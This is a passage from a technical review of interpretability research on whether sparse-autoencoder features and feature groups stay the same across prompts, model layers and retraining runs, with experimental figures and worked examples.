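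The counts for the 29 regrouped features don't add up. The text describes 27 as appropriate changes and 4 as inconsistent, which makes 31. But the changes it lists total 25: 15 from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", 4 from "Texas" to "California", 3 from "Dallas" to "Oakland", 2 from "say Texas" to "say California", and 1 from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Adding the 4 inconsistent ones gives 29, so the 27 is probably a mistake for 25.

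This pair is also unusually favourable. Birardi and Paulo place its overlap of 0.56 (148 out of 265) at about the 93rd percentile, compared with an average of 0.465 for US states. Birardi's first version used the same pair and found that 25 of 39 selected features transferred from Dallas to Oakland. The features that transferred came from earlier layers, averaging layer 6.3 compared with 16.4 for the rest.

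The 15 features whose names change from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento" may still play the same role on both prompts. The method names a "say" feature after a content word near the small word on which it fires, so the name depends on the prompts used. For example, a feature that fires on "is" before any state capital would get both names without changing.

The frozen weights also limit how much such a feature could change. A feature's direct effect on each possible next token is its activation multiplied by a fixed number for that token and a scaling factor that depends on the prompt. If a feature with one decoder vector has fixed numbers of 0.3 for "Austin" and 0.2 for "Sacramento", its direct effect will favour Austin by the same ratio on both prompts. It could help with both answers by raising the scores of state capitals in general, while other features determine which capital scores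 highest. Its role would then be constant, and "say a state capital" would be a better name. Alternatively, it could act through later layers, where the Jacobian can change its effect.

Feature 74108 at layer 20 can seem to change roles between prompts if its description is too narrow. It fires on "is" and on other small words before "capital", and its highest activation, 63.31, comes immediately before that word. The description "say capital" covers all of these cases, including those that "detects 'is'" misses. This interpretation is based on when the feature fires. An experiment that changed only the feature's activation would be a better test of what it does.

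### Moving features from one prompt to another

Birardi and Paulo ran such experiments on groups of features. In their swap test, they take a prompt about one state and try to make the model name another state's capital. They multiply the contributions of the first state's features by −2 and those of the second state's features by 20, then check whether the second state's capital appears in the model's output. They take the groups from one prompt's graph and intervene on them in a different prompt, so the test is directly relevant to whether a group's role carries over between prompts.

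They compared the groups with two kinds of control. Random sets have the same number of features in each layer but contain none from the relevant supernodes. Influence-matched sets contain the most influential features, up to the same total influence as the group. The figures are the percentages of successful swaps:

| Domain | Pairs | Supernode groups | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
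| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 50.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 56 | 16.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets for paintings cover 90 pairs. For US states, the supernode groups succeeded where the influence-matched sets failed on 1,686 pairs, and the reverse happened on 5. The difference for paintings could be due to chance.

The 72.8 percent is a best case. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, each at the standard strength and at a tuned one, and kept the best result. With all the supernodes at the standard strength, the success rate was 31.4 percent. They also tuned the strength for the influence-matched sets, but had no combinations to choose from there.

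In a separate test with Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, sets of the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features succeeded for 6, 12 and 2 percent of the states. The rates were 63, 69 and 82 percent in an earlier version of the test, which gave these features their supernode labels and searched over combinations. Extra attempts alone don't explain the higher rates, because the same search failed for all 49 states when Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on 22 hand-selected features. The labels evidently help the search find a combination that works, but the gap between 72.8 and 4.2 percent also reflects an advantage in how the search was set up.

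The 0.7 percent figure for random sets also has a problem. It is supposed to come from keeping the best of three random sets for each pair, but single random sets at the standard strength succeeded in 4.6 percent of 7,350 runs, or about 338 times. Each pair can account for at most three of those successes, so at least 113 pairs, or 4.6 percent, must have had a successful set. The two figures can't both be right if the same scoring rule applies. The fairest comparison is probably 31.4 percent for the groups against 4.6 percent for random sets, both at the standard strength and without selection, and the groups still do far better.

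Removing an answer is much easier than installing one. At the standard settings, the supernode groups suppressed the original capital on 92.8 percent of pairs, but random sets did so on 83.4 percent. So if a researcher switches off a group called "Texas" and the model stops answering "Austin", that is weak evidence that the group represents Texas. *Circuit-Diff* found a similar asymmetry on 24 edited facts. Amplifying the top 5 percent of its selected features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of the graph's most influential features. Suppressing features lowered the old answer's score about equally well with either selection method.

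Some failed swaps show that a label was too narrow. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Vermont to Kansas, the model produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka, so the group seems to represent cities in Kansas. Other failures depended on strength. For one set of 42 pairs with Oklahoma as the target, the standard multiplier of 20 produced garbled text, but a multiplier of 5 gave the right answer on 37. A feature's effect at twenty times its usual strength does not always show what it does at its usual strength.

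### What a feature can do and what the model uses it for

The choice between singular and plural verbs is a good test of premise 4 because the right answer is known and the sentence structure is easy to vary. Solinsky and Pakhomov (November 2026) studied this choice in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mainly using Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. They trained separate dictionaries on the model's token embeddings and on the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks. They name features by layer, component and index, as in 4:attn:429.

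To measure a feature's role, they use pairs of sentences that differ only in number, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They run the plural sentence but give one feature the value it has in the singular sentence, then calculate

strength = (P after the change − P plural) / (P singular − P plural)

where P is the model's preference for singular verbs, combined over 367 verbs. If P is −2 for the plural sentence, +2 for the singular one and 0 after the change, the feature accounts for half of the difference. A single verb pair would not be enough, because a feature that affects the choice between "is" and "are" may be about tense instead of number.

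The table shows the average strength of the leading plural feature in each of three models, for three kinds of sentence. A value above 1 means that changing the feature overshot the result for the singular sentence.

| Model | Feature | "The dogs in the park …" | "The dogs that the woman sees …" | "The man that the dogs …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | we:97 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | we:533 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
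| Llama 3.1 8B | we:440 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

These features come from the dictionaries for the token table, so their activation on a given noun is identical in every sentence. Any change in the effect of the same noun must come from the rest of the model. The effect always has the same direction, but in two of the models its relative size more than doubles between sentence types. Part of this difference may come from the nouns in each set of sentences, and part from dividing by the original gap between singular and plural, which is smaller in some sentence types.

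Feature 4:attn:429 has the same effect in every sentence, which helps in some and harms in others. It promotes plural verbs, and the model uses it only when other words separate the subject from the verb. It is active on every token of the clause that follows a plural subject. This helps the model choose the right verb at the end of "The dogs that the woman sees". But in "The boys that the mother", the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular, and the feature still promotes a plural one. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed it from the last token, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. The feature's role across prompts is therefore to promote plural verbs, not to make the verb agree with its subject.

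When Solinsky and Pakhomov set feature 4:mlp:961 to a high value on the last token of sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. But in the unmodified model, its value there follows the number of the second noun, "woman", not "dogs". The model therefore doesn't use the feature to make the verb agree with "dogs", although it would have the right effect if it fired. To exclude such cases, Solinsky and Pakhomov also require a feature's natural values to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences. The swap test has no equivalent check on the prompt it alters, so it can show that a group can produce an answer there, but not that the model would normally use that group.

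Estimating a feature's effect from a tiny change can also mislead. Solinsky and Pakhomov first searched for important features this way. For sentences like "The man that the dogs", the search found one plural feature in the first MLP block and missed two others. Full-sized changes showed that those two also had strong effects. Attribution graphs have a related limitation because they hold attention fixed, so an edge leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

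### Groups as the unit of comparison

If several features contribute to the same function, their combined effect may be steadier than the effect of any one of them. Suppose two features contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to an answer on one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.7 on another. Each feature's role looks unstable, but their total is 1 on both prompts. *Circuit-Diff* found that changing a single node rarely has much effect on the answer, and attributes this to concepts being spread over several features.

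Birardi and Paulo's experiments also favour groups, though the right size varies. To change a prompt about Alibaba's founder into one about Facebook's, they needed all 67 features in the target group. Amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential failed at all four strengths tested. But a small group can work nearly as well as a large one if its members are well chosen. For Dallas, the 22 features a person had selected redirected the model from 38 of the 49 other states, with about 4 features amplified in each run. The automatic groups succeeded from 40 states but used about 97 features. Both relied on the same much larger sets, about 1,250 features on average, to suppress the original state.

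Similar vectors are not enough to identify such a group. In one graph, for a prompt about Michael Jordan, Birardi compared supernodes with clusters of features that fired on similar tokens of that prompt. Across the probe prompts, the features' activation patterns had an average similarity of 0.762 within supernodes and 0.130 within clusters. The difference is partly due to the supernodes being built from behaviour on those prompts, but the comparison still shows that features that fire together on one prompt may behave very differently on others.

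Someone who matches supernodes (groups of features) by name would treat "say Austin" and "say Sacramento" as different units, although the same 15 features moved from one to the other and matching by identifier would treat them as the same. Comparing a group's role across prompts therefore requires a fixed list of feature identifiers. The comparison also depends on how finely features are sorted. Birardi and Paulo use four types, but most of the clustering algorithms they ran on the same data found between 8 and 13 natural divisions. Finer types would give a feature more ways to change its role, so the percentage that stay the same would probably fall.

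Grouping features is easiest to justify when they are duplicates. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829, which both mark plural nouns, interact with later features in almost the same way in every circuit they mapped. Two features that promote plural verbs, 5:attn:966 and 5:attn:993, were always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that in each case the dictionary split what should have been a single feature.

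Such duplicates can distort a graph. Suppose a pruning step removes every feature with less than 4 percent of the total influence. A single feature with 6 percent would stay, but two duplicates with 3 percent each would both be removed. Adding their influence together before pruning solves this, and is safe as long as the two features have the same effect on the rest of the model.

Other plural features share a role without being duplicates. Feature 108 in the token-table dictionary responds mainly to words for people, such as "women" and "teachers", and feature 1173 to objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets". Changing either has a similar effect on the verb. Merging them makes sense in a study of verb agreement, but would lose the distinction between people and objects in a study of what the nouns mean. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that an MLP can also respond differently to two features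 whose directions overlap, and that there is no established way to check whether it does. So even 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 are known to be interchangeable only for choosing the number of a verb.

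## One concept under several layer numbers

The layer in an identifier is the one whose activity vectors researchers used to train the dictionary. A model can carry the same information through many layers, and each layer's dictionary can have its own feature for it, so the layer number doesn't identify where the model represents a concept.

One concept can appear under several layer numbers because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose the stream is (2, 0) on text about Texas, and the next two blocks add (0, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.7). The stream becomes (2, 0.5) and then (2.1, 1.2), so the first entry still carries the information about Texas. Three dictionaries trained separately at these sites would each need a feature that points roughly along (1, 0). Feature numbering is arbitrary, so this might be feature 812 in the first dictionary, 96 in the second and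 4410 in the third. A researcher counting active features would count three, although the information was added to the stream only once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise notes that every per-layer dictionary can relearn a feature that persists.

### Chains of similar features

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured how common such duplicates are in GPT-2 small. They used Joseph Bloom's twelve dictionaries, which have 24,576 features each, and correlated the activations of features at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. They call a feature "passed through" if its correlation with some feature at the next layer is at least 0.95. One chain of passed-through features responds to panic:

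| Identifier | Neuronpedia's description | Correlation with next layer's match |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3/18762 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
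| 5/21017 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

The last feature's match is at layer 6, so this concept has at least seven identifiers. Neither the indices nor the descriptions make the connection obvious.

The first and last features in a chain may be less alike than adjacent ones. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the angles between successive features can add up. For the five correlations that link layer 0 to layer 5, they can total about 50 degrees, so the correlation between the first and last features in the table is only guaranteed to be at least 0.64. In some chains, the subject changes. Feature 2/24349 fires on "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related feature two layers later, 4/8314, is specific to evidence presented in court.

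Dividing the total number of features by twelve would not correct the overcount, because many features have no close match at the next layer. More than half appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80 percent in the later layers. The threshold for a match is strict, so a feature with a correlation of 0.94 counts as having disappeared. Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the next dictionary had failed to capture the missing features by looking for their directions in its reconstruction error. They did not find those directions there, which suggests that the model had split the information or merged it with something else.

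Feature persistence across layers also varies between models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies models trained on single-cell gene activity and finds that only 2 to 3 percent of features match a feature at the adjacent layer. It compares decoder vectors, not activations, so some of the difference from GPT-2 may come from the method of comparison.

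### Matching features by their weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match that needs no text at all. It pairs each feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another, choosing the pairing that minimises the total squared distance between their weights. They applied it to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have a learned threshold θ for each feature. Before matching, they "fold" the thresholds into the weights:

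folded encoder vector = e / θ

folded decoder vector = θd

The biases are also divided by θ, and every threshold becomes 1. The reconstruction stays the same, but a decoder vector's length now shows how much the feature adds when it barely fires.

Folding can change which features match. Suppose a feature has decoder vector (1, 0) and threshold 2. At the next layer, one candidate has decoder vector (1, 0) and threshold 10, and another has (0.8, 0.6) and threshold 2. Before folding, the first candidate matches exactly and the second is at a squared distance of 0.4. After folding, the squared distances are 64 and 1.6, so the second is closer. Balagansky and colleagues found that folding improved the matches, as judged by a language model that compared the features' published descriptions.

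Pairing features with the same index in different layers gave large errors, as expected from arbitrary numbering. With SAE Match, almost no pairs had the same meaning before layer 10, but more did after that. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, matched features stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. The poor early results may be partly due to uneven sparsity in the dictionaries, which average 141 active features at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. Choosing dictionaries with more even sparsity improved the approximation of one layer's activity from another's. In GPT-2, by contrast, features persisted more in early layers, so it isn't clear where in a model duplicates are most common.

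Paulo and Belrose think the success of SAE Match probably depends on every Gemma Scope dictionary having started from the same random seed, which they report learning from DeepMind's interpretability team. The large errors for same-index pairs show that the shared seed did not generally keep matching features at the same index. But it could still have led the dictionaries to learn similar sets of features, making matches easier to find than between dictionaries with independent starts. Balagansky and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, but the clearest test would be to repeat the Gemma experiment with a different seed at each layer.

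Features with similar weights don't necessarily fire on similar inputs either. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly. Their proof concerns two dictionaries at one site, but matching features across layers faces the same problem.

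Weight similarity is also a poor guide to which earlier features produce a later one. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a residual-stream feature at layer 7 and an MLP feature at layer 8 together predict a residual-stream feature at layer 8. In 38,125 cases, switching off the MLP feature changed the later feature's activation by at least two standard deviations. In 88 percent of these, neither earlier feature had a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, which tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, the figure was 53.6 percent. High similarity can help find copies of a feature, but relying on it misses many features that the model builds from dissimilar earlier features.

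### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching features across layers by training a single dictionary on the residual stream after every block, with each layer's vector as a separate example. An index therefore has the same weights at every layer. On a single token, a feature was usually active at just one layer, and that layer differed between tokens and prompts. They had expected a feature to start firing at some layer and continue at later ones, because the residual stream preserves information.

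To measure this, they treat a feature's activations at different layers as a distribution over layer numbers, and calculate

ratio = average variance on a single token / variance over all tokens

Suppose feature 400 fires equally strongly on two tokens, but only at layer 3 on the first and only at layer 5 on the second. The variance of the layer is 0 on each token and 1 over both tokens, so the ratio of the first variance to the second is 0. If the feature fired equally at layers 3 and 5 on both tokens, both variances would be 1 and the ratio would be 1. The measured ratios were roughly 0.01 to 0.1, which is much closer to the first case. The layer at which a given feature fired also varied from token to token. Over many tokens, the variance for one feature averaged 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all features together.

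If each layer had a separate dictionary, feature 400's content would have no single identifier. It might appear as layer 3, feature 812 on one prompt and as layer 5, feature 96 on another. Matching features by identifier would miss this shared content, which alone can make the measured overlap between two attribution graphs too low.

The single-layer pattern seems to conflict with the panic chain, whose features fire on nearly the same tokens at several consecutive layers. One possible explanation is that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. If it turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), separate dictionaries can each learn the direction at their own layer, but the all-layer dictionary has to switch to another index. Its TopK rule could also contribute, because a feature stops firing at any layer where 32 others score higher. Lawson and colleagues tested the first explanation by transforming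 each layer's vectors to make their directions more comparable. Features then fired at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained.

### Designs that change what the layer number means

Several newer designs try to give persistent information a single identifier:

| Design | Meaning of the layer number |
|---|---|
| Separate sparse autoencoders | The layer whose activity the feature helps to reconstruct |
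| Crosscoder | None, because the feature belongs to all the layers covered |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The layer where the feature takes its input |
| Residualized autoencoder | The layer where the feature describes something not predictable from an earlier layer |

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder, which gives every feature an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each layer. With superscripts for layers, it calculates

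f = ReLU(E¹x¹ + E²x² + … + Eᴸxᴸ + b)

x̂ˡ = Dˡf + cˡ

In one example, a model carries two concepts through five layers and combines them into a third, present in the last three layers. Training a separate dictionary for each layer would require 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would need 3. The crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers because it fires on the same data, even if its direction changes. In an 18-layer model, most features' directions drifted substantially across layers, though they were more stable than chance would predict.

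A crosscoder took about twice as much computation to train as separate dictionaries with the same loss. It also loses information about when the model computes something, because it needs the activity of every layer, including later ones, to calculate a single activation. A feature's decoder vectors fix its relative strength at different layers, so if a concept appears at layer 3 on one prompt and layer 5 on another, one crosscoder feature can't describe both accurately.

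Palit and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder doesn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer, because its features also contribute to later layers. For a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer and found a path of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced that path to features at layer 1. The resulting graph was simpler, but it omitted a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the model uses that chain, the graph shows the wrong mechanism.

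The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this problem in a small network built to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly with no active features at the second layer, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1, giving it a second of the same length raises the combined length only to √2, about 1.41. Activating another feature would usually increase the penalty more.

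The post also reports signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, an imbalance that separate transcoders did not show. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits, but it means that a low layer number may show only that a result was predictable from activity at that layer, not where the model computed it.

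Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the predictable part before training. They select several layers, fit a linear map with an offset from each selected layer to the next, and train the later dictionary on what remains:

remainder = later vector − (A × earlier vector + c)

Suppose the stream is (2, 0) at layer 6 and (2.2, 1.5) at layer 12, and the map predicts the layer 12 vector by multiplying the layer 6 vector by 1.1. The prediction is (2.2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1.5). The remainder is zero along the first axis, so the layer 12 dictionary doesn't need a second feature for the information along that axis.

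On Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained 78 to 86 percent of the original variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary ones, but their decoder vectors were less redundant. Poduval and colleagues also replaced the activity at four layers in a single run. In that test, the new dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary ones with 160 or 320 active features per vector, but worse when very few features could be active.

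The layer number in this design depends on which layers the researchers chose. If they had selected layers 0 and 12 but not 6, the remainder at layer 12 would be different, and so would its features. The full identifier must therefore include the selected layers and the fitted maps. A concept could also still have several identifiers if the model computes it at different layers on different prompts. For example, a concept computed at layer 5 on one prompt and layer 11 on another could first appear under layers 6 and 12 respectively, with unrelated indices.

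## What happens to features when the dictionary is retrained

Premise 5 is that another training run would find the same unit. The simplest test is to retrain the dictionary on the same model and data, with the same settings, and change only the seed, the number that determines the dictionary's random starting weights. A feature that belongs to the model should reappear. Most published figures for how often this happens are between 30 and 75 percent, and they vary partly because researchers differ in how they decide that two features are the same.

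### Matching features from two runs

Feature numbering is arbitrary, so researchers match features by their vectors, usually by the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors. Most count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between matched vectors. Two random vectors with 768 entries, the length of GPT-2's activation vectors, nearly always have a similarity within 0.15 of zero, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a match can be far from an exact copy, because at a similarity of 0.7, about half of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

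Researchers can match each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose run A has decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and run B has (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1):

| | B1 (0.96, 0.28) | B2 (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| A2 (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.6 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so all of run A's features count as recurring. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and must then pair A2 with B2, at a similarity of only 0.6, so half of them count as recurring. Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and got almost the same set of matched features.

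Neither method accounts for when features fire, and two features can in principle have identical decoder vectors but never fire together. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether this happens in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. For features that recurred in every run, the median correlation between activations was 0.90 with the best match and 0.03 or less with the second-best. At least in these small dictionaries, features with matching decoder vectors usually fire on much the same inputs.

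### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They matched features between the dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this strict criterion, 42 percent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 percent for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

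A feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", had index 1817 in one Pythia dictionary and index 66 in the other, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.97. Feature 12314 in the first dictionary had no close counterpart in the second. It responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting when it fires. The best match the algorithm found had a similarity of 0.10 and responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no feature for those country names. Although feature 12314 had a high-scoring description, features that recurred in more runs had better-scoring descriptions on average.

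Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries. About 35 percent of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, which shows that features differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. If every feature had the same independent 42 percent chance of recurring in each run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight. The share found in only one run fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results significantly better than one that falls to zero.

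### Ninety-six runs

With enough runs, researchers can estimate a separate probability of recurrence for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one of them, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7:

reappearance rate = runs with a match / 95

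The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52 percent of features were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 percent.

More training data removes only some of the instability. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent. The share of stable features kept growing, but more and more slowly.

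### Why the figures differ

The 35 percent and 10 percent figures measure different things. Suppose a feature has a one-in-ten chance of reappearing in any other run. In a nine-run study, the chance that it is missing from all eight other runs is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so the study would often list it as found only once. Over 95 other runs, it would reappear about nine or ten times on average, and the chance that it would reappear rarely enough to count as unstable is about 3 percent.

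Studies also use different criteria for a match, and the choice can greatly change how many features count as matched. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied two criteria to the same dictionaries, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of features had a close decoder match in another run, but only 1.7 percent met Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion.

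In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models. The table adds their results and those of Lim and colleagues, all for TopK dictionaries.

| Study | Model and site | Features | Criterion | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
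| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder, in both other runs | 64% |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, residual stream | 2,048 to 32,768 | Decoder | 44–68% |

Model and size don't explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, and 57 percent of the features were stable. The average reappearance rate must therefore have been at least 54 percent, still well above 42 percent. The remaining difference probably comes from the criterion and the site.

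Across the models, layers and dictionary sizes that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5 percent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B to 47 percent in a 65,536-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less from run to run, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no uniform effect of size.

The number of features allowed to fire, k, has a clearer effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 in their main setting, the share of unstable features rose from 5 to 12 percent. Lim and colleagues found 64 percent of features stable with k = 64 but only 3 percent with k = 256. Most features in the k = 256 dictionary never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16 percent were stable.

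Studies disagree about whether ReLU dictionaries are more reproducible than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3 percent of the features in a ReLU dictionary were unstable, though it explained less of the variance than a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity (83 percent versus 89 percent). Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more reproducible, but Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most reproducible. Their ReLU dictionary had many features that rarely fired, which lowered its average and may explain the disagreement.

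Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order, so their figures measure only the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes features easier to match, so retraining a dictionary on reshuffled text may recover fewer of the old features.

### What the unstable features are like

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as the letters "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and related negations. Among features with well-scoring descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones.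 GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy using only their descriptions.

Unstable features also contributed less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features still worsened predictions much more.

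A feature can fail to reappear even when the new dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run learns the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). Each set contains three perpendicular unit vectors, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

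Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in real dictionaries. The main directions spanned by the unstable features from one training run captured the unstable features from a second run almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. They also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the dictionaries recovered much of the plane.

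However, the shared region that the unstable features occupied in GPT-2 had about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Knowing that a lost feature came from a region this large is little help in finding it again. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often when the dictionary was retrained. They had expected these features to be unstable, because a crowded region seems to offer many alternative directions. They measured crowding as the mean similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, ranking by crowding alone would place the stable one higher 82 percent of the time. The figure was 61 percent for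 activation frequency and 87 percent for six statistics combined.

The matched features fired on the same tokens, and their activations agreed most closely in the most crowded regions. This counts against the explanation that features in crowded regions match only because several directions are nearby. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold concepts important enough for every run to represent, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

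All six statistics come from a single dictionary, so someone could estimate which features would recur without training several dictionaries. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model.

### A control with an untrained model

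Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. The stable features in the ordinary GPT-2 therefore depend on something the model learned, not only on how the dictionary was trained.

Many features of the untrained model, and of the dictionaries with frozen random parts, still had descriptions that scored well. Even a random network passes on information about which token it received, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore see recurrence as a useful check alongside description scores.

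### Important features that do not recur

The removal tests suggest that unstable features matter little, but Delisle and Tan found that the features researchers are most likely to study are often unstable. They ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each feature to zero. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In seven of the ten models, the top 50 recurred less often than features in the dictionary as a whole.

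They trace this to massive activations, unusually large values that appear in a few entries of the activity vector at a few token positions. These values make a single direction account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models. A dictionary can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose it is the first axis and the vector to reconstruct is (12, 0, 0):

| Run | Decoder vectors | Activations | Sum of activations |
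|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 |

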